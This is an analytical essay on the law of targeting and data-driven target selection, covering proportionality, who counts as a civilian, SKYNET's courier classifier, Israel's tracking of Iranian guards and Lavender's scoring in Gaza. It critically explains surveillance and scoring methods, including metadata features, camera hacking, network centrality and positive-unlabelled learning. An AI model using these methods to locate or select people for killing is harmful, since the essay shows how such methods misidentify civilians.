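Other rules cover attacks meant to frighten civilians. Article 51(2) prohibits violence or threats whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians, and the Yugoslav tribunal convicted Galić on that basis for the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. The words "primary purpose" leave a gap, because an army can say that it attacked a building for its military use and that the fear was a side effect. Reports that Israel chose "power targets" in Gaza partly to put pressure on civilians raise this difficulty. However, article 52 protects a building with no military use, whatever the attacker's purpose. Article 54 also forbids destroying drinking-water installations to deny civilians the water, even if the aim is only to make them leave.

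The Protocol applies the word "direct" to the advantage but not to the harm. Gillard concludes that an attacker must count harm that arrives late or through several steps if the attacker could reasonably foresee it. For example, bombing a power station can stop water-purification plants, so that people drink dirty water and some die of disease weeks later. Those deaths count if each step was foreseeable. The attacker must also consider shortages of spare parts that would make the harm worse, even if another country's sanctions caused them. Planned repairs can reduce the expected harm, but usually only a little, because wars are unpredictable. Gillard calls it "counter-intuitive and perverse" to justify more harm by expecting aid agencies to relieve it.

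Gillard limits this chain by arguing that an attacker need not count harm caused by someone else's conduct rather than by the physical effects of the attack. The attacker would not count prisoners the enemy executes in revenge for a strike, but would count civilians the bomb kills after the enemy forces them to stand around the target.

The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual takes a narrower view. It requires attackers to consider immediate or direct harm but lets them leave out remote harm, because many later events could prevent or worsen it and because the party that controls the population has the main duty to protect it. Under this test, deaths at a hospital soon after an attack cuts its power would count, but the poverty of a dead fighter's family would not. The experts behind the air-warfare manual could not agree on how far to include knock-on effects.

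Gillard's reading fits the text of the Protocol better. The American concern about prediction is serious, but an attacker can address most of it by giving uncertain harm less weight rather than none. The two readings produce very different results in a city, where an estimate of deaths within the blast radius would miss the disease that follows a power cut.

### When an army may attack an associate

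A proportionality assessment depends on who counts as a civilian. Suppose a strike on a commander in a flat is expected to kill his brother-in-law and four civilians as well. If the brother-in-law is also a civilian, the expected civilian harm is five deaths. If the software classes him as a fighter, that number falls to four and his death counts towards the military advantage. Misclassifying him therefore distorts both the expected harm and the expected advantage.

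An army may directly attack only combatants, fighters and civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, besides objects that are military objectives, as the ICRC explains in its online casebook. Knowing, employing or marrying a fighter is not enough. In its 2009 guidance on direct participation, the ICRC proposed three conditions, all of which an act must meet:

1. The act is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
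2. The act causes that harm directly, in one step, or is an integral part of an operation that does.
3. The person's act is designed to help one side and hurt the other.

A civilian who meets these conditions loses protection for as long as the act lasts, including preparation and the journey there and back. But under the ICRC's guidance, an army may attack members of an armed group at any time, even when they are asleep, if they have a "continuous combat function", meaning that their lasting role is to take a direct part in hostilities. The group's recruiters, fundraisers and cooks remain civilians under the guidance unless they also fight.

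The US Department of Defense uses a broader test of membership. Under this test, anyone who belongs to an enemy armed group, formally or in practice, is open to attack at any time, whatever their job. Signs of formal membership include an oath, a rank or a uniform. For membership in practice, the department's manual lists signs such as following the group's orders, entering safe houses closed to outsiders, and travelling with members in remote places or during operations.

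Critics of the ICRC's test complain that it favours irregular groups, since an enemy may attack a national army's cook at any time but not an insurgent group's cook. The ICRC replies that armed groups seldom have uniforms or reliable membership lists, so targeting people by their function puts fewer civilians at risk. Relational data make this reply more persuasive. The United States includes shared journeys and visits to the same address among the signs of membership, but members' relatives and drivers routinely show the same patterns.

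| Associate | ICRC's test | US test |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Open to attack while taking fighters or ammunition into combat, or at any time if this is a continuous combat function | Open to attack at any time if a member of the group |
| Financier | Civilian unless he or she also fights | Open to attack if a member; outside donors are disputed |
| Police officer | Civilian unless the force is part of the armed forces or the officer fights | Ordinary policing gives no ground for attack, but membership of an armed group does |
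| Spouse | Civilian | Civilian unless a member in his or her own right |

Whether a driver is directly participating in hostilities depends on the journey. The ICRC's guidance treats taking ammunition to a firing position at the front as direct participation, but not taking it from a factory to a port. Israel's High Court likewise treated driving fighters to or from the place of combat as direct participation. A brother-in-law who takes the commander to his office is a harder case, because the office may be a command post or a shop. A taxi driver who does not know who his passenger is keeps his protection. An army may attack the commander in the car, but a civilian driver's death counts as incidental harm.

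Whether financiers can be targeted depends heavily on which test is applied. Financing is usually several steps away from any attack, so the ICRC's condition of direct causation excludes it, and Israel's High Court also considered financial aid too indirect. American forces have gone further. In 2009 the staff of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported that about 50 Afghan drug traffickers with links to the insurgency were on a list of people the military could kill or capture.

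Police officers are civilians by default. Article 43 allows a state to make an armed police force part of its armed forces, but it must then notify the other side. An armed group that governs territory may mix its police with its fighters without announcing it. When Israel bombed police in Gaza in December 2008, it argued that the force belonged to Hamas's military. A United Nations mission led by Richard Goldstone found that the police were a civilian agency, though some officers may also have belonged to armed groups. If the mission was right, being on the police payroll could not by itself justify attacking someone.

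A commander's wife is the clearest case of a civilian whose death counts in full, because sharing a home, cooking and offering a bed are not direct participation in hostilities. She is perhaps also the most exposed to attack, because her address and phone may be the best evidence of where he sleeps.

### The dispute over numbers

*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) raises the concern that numbers are replacing judgement in proportionality assessments. Its main example is the casualty ceiling, or "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", below which an officer may approve a strike without asking a superior. Dorsey mentions American ceilings and a reported Israeli allowance of 20 civilian deaths for an ordinary fighter. A ceiling formally settles who makes the decision, but Dorsey argues that in practice it can start to look like a number of deaths that the law permits.

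This could happen in several ways. A commander who first sees an estimate of eight deaths may stay near eight when new intelligence suggests twenty, an effect called anchoring. Officers may trust a computer's output too readily, which is known as automation bias. They may also lose the skill of making the assessment if they seldom do it unaided. Dorsey presents these mostly as risks and acknowledges that decision-support software could sometimes help protect civilians.

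*The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026), a later article by Dorsey, traces the faith in numbers back to the Vietnam War and adds that precautions have to come before the proportionality assessment and continue during it. An officer who begins with "twelve expected deaths, ceiling fifteen" may approve the strike without asking whether a smaller bomb or a later hour would reduce the expected deaths to two. This is the stronger of Dorsey's objections because it doesn't depend on a theory of bias. Article 57 requires planners to reduce harm wherever feasible, even if it is already below a ceiling.

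Defenders of estimates reply that without them commanders would have to guess, and their guesses would differ. Gillard supports methods for estimating damage because they give commanders the information they need and promote "objectivity and consistency". *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanization and Objectivization* (2026) goes further, arguing that AI is likely to make some elements of distinction, proportionality and precautions more objective. If one headquarters accepts ten expected deaths to kill a junior fighter and another refuses two to kill his commander, written estimates at least let a reviewer notice the difference. But consistency alone does not protect civilians, because an army can keep making the same mistake.

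The two camps are partly arguing about different uses of numbers. How many people sleep in a building is a factual question that a tested model may answer better than a tired analyst, but whether their deaths would be excessive is a value judgment. Gillard accepts numbers for the factual question but says that no mechanical formula can settle the value judgment. Dorsey worries that officers under time pressure will let a casualty estimate replace that judgment.

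The law does not specify how many civilian deaths a given military gain can justify, and it would be difficult to do so. States agreed on the word "excessive" without attaching a figure to it. The value of a target also changes with the circumstances. Killing the rocket commander may matter a great deal on the night before an offensive and very little when a ceasefire is about to begin. Lawyers cannot easily work out a ratio from past strikes either, because armies keep most of their assessments secret and often follow stricter policies than the law requires. In 2010, for example, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan required commanders to establish that no civilians were present before approving an air strike. That order reflected the force's policy at the time and is little guide to how many deaths its lawyers would have considered excessive. Sari calls proportionality an "absolute ceiling"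 on incidental harm, meaning a legal limit that no attack may exceed, not a number that applies to every attack.

Courts use the standard of a reasonable commander instead of a rate. The judges in the Galić case asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Later versions of the test replaced "person" with "commander". The test leaves officers what the ICRC's commentary calls "a fairly broad margin of judgment", so two commanders may decide differently and both act lawfully. They must still act in good faith, and even an honest decision fails the test if it is unreasonable.

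This breadth is a drawback because the standard comes largely from the training and habits of armed forces. If those forces grow used to higher casualties, their idea of a reasonable decision may shift as well. The standard also makes the software part of the inquiry. A commander who relied on an estimate of three deaths would need good grounds for trusting it, such as knowing when someone last checked who lived in the building and whether the model counted children who had no phones.

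## Finding leaders through couriers, guards and drivers: SKYNET and Tehran

Senior commanders often give up their phones because an enemy can trace them. Their couriers, guards and drivers find it harder to go without phones, so intelligence agencies follow those people instead. American analysts did not know who al-Qaeda's couriers in Pakistan were, and tried to identify them by searching the records of about 55 million phones. By most accounts, Israeli analysts watching Tehran knew which guard protected which official. A search like the American one is likely to pick out the wrong people. In Tehran, the greater danger was to guards whom the Israelis had probably identified correctly, and to anyone else near the leader when the missiles arrived.

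### What SKYNET looked for

SKYNET was a program of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications. The Intercept (2015) revealed it using documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had given to journalists. The program analyzed metadata, which record a phone's calls, times and locations but not what anyone said. The call records came in bulk from Pakistan's main phone companies, though the documents do not show how the NSA got them.

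In one set of slides that The Intercept published, analysts asked who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, whom the traveller called on arriving, who else was in the area then, and who left shortly afterwards. They also looked for phones that only received calls, often went off the network, or changed SIM cards unusually often. A courier who fears surveillance might behave like this, but so might a salesman who has customers in two cities, a cheap phone and nowhere reliable to charge it.

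The analysts also examined a person's links. They searched for shared contacts, for "sidekicks" who made the same journey, and for phones one or two steps away from a known suspect's. After examining the phones present at a suspected meeting, they were to "repeat procedure with resulting selectors" (identifiers such as phone numbers). Each repetition can bring in people further from the original suspect. If every phone leads to ten new ones, the third round reaches 1,000. But the slides also include a human analyst, who was to evaluate the travel reports and set priorities, so a high score did not decide the outcome by itself.

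### Seven known couriers and 55 million phones

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) contains a narrower experiment that NSA analysts presented in June 2012. They had seven phones that they attributed to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders and wanted to find others that "behave similarly". This time they compared patterns of behaviour instead of following calls outward from the known phones. They scored every phone seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, using up to 80 measurements of each phone's travel and communications.

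To test the method, the analysts trained a model on six of the seven phones and compared the seventh phone's score with those of 100,000 randomly drawn phones, which they assumed belonged to nobody of interest. They repeated the test, leaving out each of the seven in turn. Their early method compared each phone with the couriers' average. With the threshold low enough to catch half the couriers, it also flagged at least 20% of the random phones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, flagged only 0.18% of them while catching the same share of couriers.

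The analysts then looked for more examples to train on. They searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile phones whose travel patterns looked "interesting". With these added, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%, again with half the couriers missed. Another measure on the same slide, based on how highly the known couriers ranked, got slightly worse. A phone number in a report about a courier may belong to a relative, or to someone the report's author mistook for a courier. And since the analysts had picked the extra phones partly for their travel, they were training the model to identify couriers by that kind of travel.

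Both false-alarm rates look tiny until someone applies them to a whole country. If *N* is the number of phones, *c* the number that belong to couriers, *h* the share of couriers' phones the model catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of flagged phones that really belong to couriers is

*hc* / (*hc* + *f*(*N* − *c*)).

Here *N* is about 55 million and *h* is 0.5. Nobody has published *c*, so the table tries two guesses.

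| False-alarm rate | Other people's phones flagged | Couriers' share of the list if *c* = 100 | Couriers' share if *c* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | about 99,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 0.008% | about 4,400 | 1.1% | 10% |

Even at the lower rate, half the names on the list would be right only if there were about 8,800 couriers' phones in Pakistan. A leadership in hiding is unlikely to have employed so many couriers. Because so many phones belong to other people, a classifier that wrongly flags only one in 12,500 of them could still produce a list made up almost entirely of people who aren't couriers.

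The rates are unreliable. In a sample of 100,000 phones, 0.008% is eight phones. With seven couriers, missing one more or one fewer changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points. If some of the seven worked together, their habits were probably more alike than those of couriers who had never met, and the test would have been too easy.

The analysts looked at the highest scores and did not propose to treat every phone above that threshold as a courier's, so the table is also unfair to them. Of the top 500 phones, 21 were already "tasked", or under surveillance by the agency, and six of those were in the top 100. In the analysts' simulation, 500 phones picked at random would have included fewer than one tasked phone. The ranking therefore contained information about whom the agency suspected. The analysts concluded that they were "on the right track", but called the results preliminary.

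But whether a phone was tasked is a poor measure of whether it belonged to a courier. The Intercept found that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's own intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". Counting tasked phones gives a model a higher score for matching the agency's existing suspicions, including any mistaken ones. The count doesn't show who owned the other 479 phones, who may have been undiscovered couriers or people who travelled a lot. Anwar and Klonowska (2025) make a similar criticism in *The Techno-Legal Co-production of Terrorist Suspects*. They read the slides as showing that the analysts kept adjusting the algorithm until the people they expected to see were at the top of the list.

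### Ahmad Zaidan and the question of strikes

The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The NSA's slide shows his photograph and his terrorism watch-list number. It lists him as working for Al Jazeera and as a member of both al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either organisation.

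Zaidan's job could easily explain his score. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden more than once, had received several recorded messages from him, and reported on the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Peter Bergen, an American journalist who interviewed bin Laden in 1997, pointed out that any reporter who had spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect by the same standard. A model trained only on movements and calls cannot distinguish al-Qaeda's couriers from journalists who interview its leaders.

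The watch-list number suggests that the government suspected Zaidan before SKYNET scored him, although the slides contain no evidence for the label. The high score is therefore easy to misread as confirmation. If an official put him on the list because he travelled to militant areas and phoned militants, the score only counts the same facts again.

The agency could also have wanted to watch Zaidan without believing that he belonged to al-Qaeda, since a reporter who has met a fugitive is as obvious a lead as the rocket commander's sister. In a letter of May 2010, bin Laden warned that the Americans might be monitoring journalists, especially Zaidan, without their knowledge, and might hide a tracking chip in their belongings before a meeting. The CIA did find bin Laden's house in Pakistan by following a courier, partly through the pattern of his calls.

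It is unknown whether a SKYNET score ever led to a drone strike. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was speaking of American practice in general. Anwar and Klonowska write that drones attacked some of the people on SKYNET's list, but the slides do not identify any such person. Zaidan sued the US government in 2017, alleging that his SKYNET score had put him on a list of people it could kill. A federal judge dismissed his claim because he could connect the two lists only by speculation and had not named anyone on SKYNET's list whom American forces had struck. A plaintiff without access to classified records would struggle to show more, so the dismissal is weak evidence that no connection existed. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used the results, and Anwar and Klonowska found little credible information about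 the program after 2016, including whether it has ended.

### Guards' phones in the June 2025 war

On 16 June 2025, the fourth day of a war with Israel, Iran's Supreme National Security Council met in a bunker about 30 metres under a mountain slope in western Tehran. The president and the other officials came in separate cars and left their phones behind. Soon after they sat down, Israeli jets dropped six bombs on the entrances. Everyone in the bunker survived, but when the officials dug their way out, they found the bodies of a few guards.

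That August, the New York Times' *Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link* reported that Israel had found the meeting by hacking the phones of bodyguards waiting outside. Guards' phones had also helped Israel find several nuclear scientists in the first days of the war. The newspaper interviewed nine Israeli officials and seven people from Iran's government and Revolutionary Guards, so its account does not depend on one side's claims. Both sides might still prefer this explanation to others. Iranian officials may find it easier to blame a careless guard than to admit there was a spy in the room, and Israeli officials may be content for them to do so.

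Iran's own precautions seem to have made its senior figures easier to find. Fearing assassinations, Khamenei had ordered large numbers of bodyguards for them. Officials and scientists had to give up their smartphones, but the ban did not at first cover the guards, some of whom posted on social media while at work. "Using so many bodyguards is a weakness that we imposed on them," an Israeli defence official told the newspaper. Iran extended the ban to guards after the first day of the war, and Iranian officials believe someone broke it on 16 June.

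The strike also shows a limit of this kind of tracking, which is that a guard's phone gives only the guard's position. The leaders were deep underground, while the guards were at the doors, where the bombs fell. The Israelis may well have aimed at the doors to trap the people inside, but either way, those who died were the guards who had unknowingly given away the meeting.

Another Iranian crackdown on guards' phones set Israel back only temporarily, according to officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026). One official said a guard who cannot use his phone on duty will check it the minute his shift ends. If the phone comes back on near the same street at the same hour every day, it still reveals where he works and when, and it can be tracked to his home.

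### The killing of Ali Khamenei

On the morning of 28 February 2026, as the United States and Israel began a new war on Iran, Israeli missiles killed Khamenei at his compound near Pasteur Street in central Tehran. *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution*, a Financial Times article syndicated in the Irish Times, describes in detail how Israel found him. Most of its sources are unnamed, including more than half a dozen current and former Israeli intelligence officials.

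Two people told the newspaper that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years before. One camera showed where the guards and drivers of senior officials liked to park their own cars. Algorithms added details to a dossier on each guard, including his address, hours, route to work and the official he usually protected. This is pattern-of-life analysis that uses one man's routine to find another man. If the three guards who always accompany a certain general all park early on a Saturday, an analyst can guess that the general is coming too.

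The cameras were one of hundreds of sources. Israel had also penetrated Iran's mobile phone networks, and one person said the intercepted data showed senior officials on their way to a meeting with Khamenei. The CIA had a human source, which both people described as more concrete. The CIA declined to comment. Israel also disrupted about a dozen phone towers near the compound, so anyone calling Khamenei's guards with a warning would have found the line busy.

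According to the Financial Times, Israeli doctrine requires two senior officers to confirm independently that the target is at the location and who is with him. This protects people better if the officers use different sources, such as a camera feed and a human informant.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that, according to Israeli officials, their services had followed the almost weekly meetings of Khamenei and his closest advisers for much of the previous year, which makes the operation seem less like a sudden breakthrough. The officials also described a new, classified AI platform that searches data taken from Iran for clues to leaders' movements and behaviour. They called it one of the most important advances in espionage in a decade, but did not explain what it contributed to this strike. The software may have been essential or merely convenient, since the services already had this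 surveillance and a human source. Officials who run human sources also have a reason to credit software, because doing so helps hide those sources.

Knowing a group's routine does not always reveal its plans. In early March, Israel bombed a building in Qom when it expected dozens of clerics to be inside choosing Khamenei's successor, but they had moved the meeting online. An Israeli defence official said afterwards that the aim had been to prevent the meeting, not to kill the clerics.

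### Why a driver can score above a commander

A person familiar with the work told the Financial Times that Israel used social network analysis to find "unlikely centres of decision-making gravity" and new people to watch or kill. This method represents people as points and their recorded contacts as lines between them. Centrality measures then score each person by their position in the graph.

The simplest measure is degree, the number of people to whom someone has a direct link. Another is betweenness, which measures how often someone lies on the shortest route between two others. For a person *v* it is

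*B*(*v*) = Σ *σ*(*s*,*t*,*v*) / *σ*(*s*,*t*),

where the sum runs over every pair of other people *s* and *t*, *σ*(*s*,*t*) is the number of shortest routes between them, and *σ*(*s*,*t*,*v*) is the number of those routes that pass through *v*.

The earlier example of the rocket commander can be extended to five people: the commander, his sister, his driver (who is the sister's husband), his deputy, and the mechanic who looks after the car. The commander avoids phones, so the data link him only to the driver and the sister. The driver is linked to all four of the others, including the deputy, whom he collects for meetings, and the mechanic, whom he calls about the car's brakes. There are no other links.

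| Person | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 4 | 5 |
| Commander | 2 | 0 |
| Sister | 2 | 0 |
| Deputy | 1 | 0 |
| Mechanic | 1 | 0 |

The driver's betweenness is 5 because the other four people form six pairs, and every pair except the commander and his sister is connected only through the driver. The commander ties with his sister on both measures, and the deputy, who would take over if the commander died, ties with the mechanic.

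These numbers describe the graph correctly, but they are poor evidence of command because the lines show who is in contact, not who gives orders to whom. A careful leader avoids recorded contact because he is a leader, while his driver makes calls all day. Missing data can also distort the numbers. Suppose the commander and the deputy meet every week without phones. If an analyst learned of the meetings and added the missing line, the driver's betweenness would fall to 3.5 and the commander's would rise to 0.5, although the organisation had not changed.

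A central position is good evidence for deciding whom to follow. Watching the driver can lead to the commander, and the score ranks the driver first. But someone using the same ranking to choose whom to kill might mistake the driver for a hidden chief, when he is central only because of his job. The Financial Times' source mentioned watching and killing together. Nobody has reported which measures Israel calculates, or whether it keeps the two uses separate.

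A driver's usefulness to the enemy's communications does not by itself make him a lawful target. Killing the most connected person can disrupt an organisation even if he does not command it, and in the example it would, at least until the deputy got a phone.

### What tracking associates means for the people nearby

Following a commander's guards and drivers can spare lives because it gives an army more choice of where and when to attack him. An army that knows only that he is somewhere in a district may bomb several buildings, or wait until he is in the one place it can be sure of finding him, which is often his home. A former Israeli officer told The Philadelphia Inquirer that in June 2025 missiles changed course in flight because their target, the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace commander Amir Ali Hajizadeh, had moved from his office to a nearby apartment. The New York Times, however,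 reported that he died in a bunker. If the officer is right, the tracking spared the people in the office an attack that would have missed Hajizadeh, but it also made it possible to attack him in an apartment, near neighbours who were not involved.

An agency that starts from a known leader and his assigned guards largely avoids the base-rate problem that made SKYNET's list unreliable, because it doesn't have to find the guards among 55 million strangers. It can also check for months whether a particular guard and a particular official arrive together. The reported method in Tehran was therefore much better than SKYNET at establishing identity, but it helped far less with keeping other people out of the blast.

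Reuters (2026) relayed the first Iranian state media reports on 1 March that four of Khamenei's relatives had died with him. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian harm, has since put together the most detailed list of the dead and classified them as follows:

- **Family.** The strike killed Khamenei's daughter Bushra, her 14-month-old daughter Zahra, a daughter-in-law and a son-in-law. Airwars counts all four as civilians. Khamenei's wife survived with injuries, despite early reports of her death.
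- **Staff.** Airwars describes a gardener, a long-serving servant and two administrative assistants as civilian employees, although its summary says "at least three" and not four. The two assistants were changing shifts, so both of them were there.
- **Disputed status.** Two members of another senior official's personal office also died. Airwars could not establish whether they belonged to the Revolutionary Guards.
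- **Guards and officers.** The dead included the chief of the armed forces' general staff, the defence minister, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards and other senior officers. At least five men from the leaders' protection details died too, and Airwars records them as militants.

Accounts differ on where in the compound Khamenei was. The Financial Times reports that he was at a meeting in his offices, but Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he was with family members on an above-ground floor of his residence. His location matters for judging the attack because the doctrine requires the two officers to confirm who was with him. If they did and he was at home, they may have known about the relatives and gone ahead. If he was in his offices, they may have confirmed the generals and overlooked a toddler in the next building. Neither government appears to have published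 its estimate of civilian harm.

Officials said Israel chose the moment because the meeting put many leaders in one place before they could scatter to bunkers that Israeli bombs could not reach. Nothing in these reports suggests that Israel chose it because Khamenei's family was there. An outsider cannot tell from the strike alone how much weight, if any, Israel gave to the relatives' lives.

Guards can also be killed while the person they protect survives. On the same morning, a strike in north-eastern Tehran destroyed a security post at the end of the street where former president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad lives. Airwars reports that it killed three of his bodyguards and injured him and two or three schoolchildren nearby. The house suffered little damage. The United States denied involvement, and American officials attributed the strike to Israel. According to reporting that Airwars cites, the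 guards were both protecting Ahmadinejad and holding him under house arrest, so the attackers could have meant to kill him, kill the guards or free him. It is not known how they located the post, but they could have found it without an algorithm because it stood on a public street.

By late March the Israeli military counted more than 250 senior Iranian officials killed since the opening strike. An agency that can follow guards can easily raise this number, but it is a poor measure of progress toward Israel's war aims. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that more militant subordinates had often replaced the dead, and that senior Israeli officials described the regime as battered but stable. Ariel Levite, an expert on Israeli security at the Carnegie Endowment, said that Israel had turned assassination from an occasional necessity into a strategy. Sima Shine, a former Mossad official, told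 the Financial Times that successful assassinations create a desire for more. As Israel targets more leaders, it has reason to follow more guards and drivers.

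## Lavender: scoring people by their resemblance to known militants

Israeli analysts knew which leaders they were looking for in Tehran, but in Gaza they often had no names. After Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank. In earlier wars, intelligence officers had built the case against each human target by hand, which was feasible for a few dozen senior men. The new list would include tens of thousands, mostly junior members whom Israel had not routinely tracked before. The army used a system called Lavender to find them.

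This account comes from Abraham's (2024) *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war. The army confirms that it has a database called Lavender but denies most of what the officers said about it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

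### From known members to a score

According to the officers, Lavender gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The model learned which features were common in the records of known members and then searched for the same features in everyone else's records.

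Senior officers of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described a system like this before the war. In 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, published *The Human-Machine Team* under his initials. The book included a short guide to building a "target machine". According to Abraham, the features that could raise a person's score included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. Sariel wanted to remove a human "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, although he wrote that people would still decide whether to attack.

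In February 2023 the head of the unit's AI centre, introduced as "Col. Yoav", gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a tool that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants. He said it had helped find commanders of Hamas missile squads in May 2021, and that his staff "rank the results and determine the threshold". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The book and the lecture support the officers' description of the scoring, but both predate the war, so they cannot confirm how the army used the scores during it.

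Sariel's examples show how such features can mislead. If an extended family of 60 shares one chat group and one cousin belongs to Hamas, the other 59 share a group with a militant. Changing address may be a useful sign of militancy in peacetime, but on 13 October 2023 the army ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave. One of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones "all the time" in war. A model trained on peacetime records would give many displaced people higher scores unless its developers corrected for this. Nobody has disclosed whether Lavender used these features or whether anyone made the correction.

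### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Human Rights Watch identified the method described in the lecture as positive-unlabelled learning. The developers have a list of people they believe to be militants (the positives) and a far larger number of people about whom they have established nothing (the unlabelled). An ordinary classifier would also learn from confirmed civilians. This model instead learns to separate the positives from the unlabelled, even though the unlabelled include militants the army has not found.

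This can work surprisingly well if the known militants are a random sample of all militants. Let *x* be a person's records, and suppose that every militant has the same chance *c* of being on the army's list, whatever his records look like. Then

*P*(labelled | *x*) = *c* × *P*(militant | *x*).

If *c* is 0.1, people whose records suggest an 80% chance of being a militant have an 8% chance of being on the list, and those with a 40% chance have a 4% chance. A model that has only learned to predict who is on the list therefore gives probabilities that are too low, but it still ranks people correctly. To recover the true probabilities, the developers would have to divide by *c*, so they would need to know what share of all militants they have already found. A score of 80 out of 100 therefore need not mean an 80% chance of being a militant. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an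 interview with Woodcock and Rehak (2026) about their 2026 paper on Lavender, describes the score as a statistical "likeness" to the known cases, converted to a scale of 1 to 100.

An intelligence agency's list is not a random sample, though. Analysts are more likely to know about militants who are senior, who use phones carelessly or who talk to someone already under surveillance. One of Abraham's witnesses, a senior officer called B., said that Israel had not known who the junior operatives were, and those were the people Lavender was supposed to find. The constant *c* then becomes a quantity *e*(*x*) that varies with a person's records:

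*P*(labelled | *x*) = *e*(*x*) × *P*(militant | *x*).

Suppose that 30% of the men whose records resemble those of the rocket commander's driver are militants, and that the army already knows half of those militants because they keep calling people it monitors. Suppose also that in one part of the district, 90% of the men who live quietly and seldom phone anyone are militants, but the army knows only a tenth of those militants. The model's estimate of the probability that a man is a known militant is 0.15 for the first group (0.5 × 0.3) and 0.09 for the second (0.1 × 0.9). It ranks the first group higher, even though a smaller share of them are militants, because it has partly learned whom the army tends to notice. SKYNET's analysts similarly gave their model credit for finding phones already under surveillance.

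The labels may also have been wrong. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and put civil defence workers in the training data. It also used data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. If the list includes militants at a rate *c* and civil defence workers at a rate *d*, and nobody is both, the formula becomes

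*P*(labelled | *x*) = *c* × *P*(militant | *x*) + *d* × *P*(civil defence worker | *x*).

If *c* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.05, someone who is certainly a civil defence worker gets the same score as someone with a 50% chance of being a militant. More data would not correct this, because it would make the model better at finding civil defence workers and anyone whose calls resemble theirs.

### The 90% check and the 37,000 names

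At first the army used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by the system and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. Four of the six officers said that Lavender marked some 37,000 people, and B. said this was the peak.

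If 90% of the 37,000 names were right, 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Abraham does not report how many of them the army attacked.

The 90% figure is more plausible than a comparison with SKYNET suggests, because militants are far more common in Gaza than al-Qaeda's couriers were in Pakistan. If the list was 90% right, it contained 33,300 militants, or about one in every 70 residents of Gaza. The 0.18% false-alarm rate that would have flagged about 99,000 phones in Pakistan would wrongly flag only about 4,000 people in Gaza. The sample size is not a serious problem either. If the staff checked 300 names, chance alone could move the result by about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the list would contain roughly 2,400 to 5,000 errors.

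The staff's definition of a correct answer matters more. Hamas also governed Gaza, so an affiliation with Hamas could mean a job in a ministry. Abraham's article gives 90% as the accuracy in identifying affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere treats the remaining 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing, a much narrower group. If the checkers shared the trainers' loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result, and the true number of civilians on the list could be well above 3,700. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* similarly describes the 10% as errors by Lavender's "own lax criteria".

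### The moving threshold

The figure of 3,700 also depends on the army having kept the threshold at the level used during the check. But B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the number of people marked kept changing with "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is".

Lowering the threshold normally reduces precision, the share of people on the list who really are militants. The people added all have lower scores than those already there, so if the scores help identify militants, a smaller share of the new people will be militants. The numbers below are invented, except for the size of the last list, which matches Lavender's at its peak.

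| Score | People in this band | Militants in this band | Length of list down to this band | Precision of that list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 20,000 | 18,800 | 20,000 | 94% |
| 80–89 | 10,000 | 8,200 | 30,000 | 90% |
| 70–79 | 7,000 | 3,500 | 37,000 | 82% |

Suppose that staff check their sample when the threshold is 80 and find 90% precision. Lowering the threshold to 70 lengthens the list by less than a quarter but raises the number of people wrongly marked from 3,000 to 6,500. Precision for the whole list falls to 82%. But if the army has already attacked the higher-scoring people it could find, as B. described, all the new targets on the day of the change come from the lowest band, and half of them are not militants.

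Lowering the threshold does not always reduce precision. If the people with the highest scores only resemble militants, as the Al Jazeera journalist near the top of SKYNET's list apparently did, a lower threshold could bring in a larger share of real militants. But B.'s account suggests the usual pattern, in which precision falls. When the army defined operatives more broadly, he said, "the machine started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". He objected that these people did not endanger soldiers and that it would be a shame to waste bombs on them.

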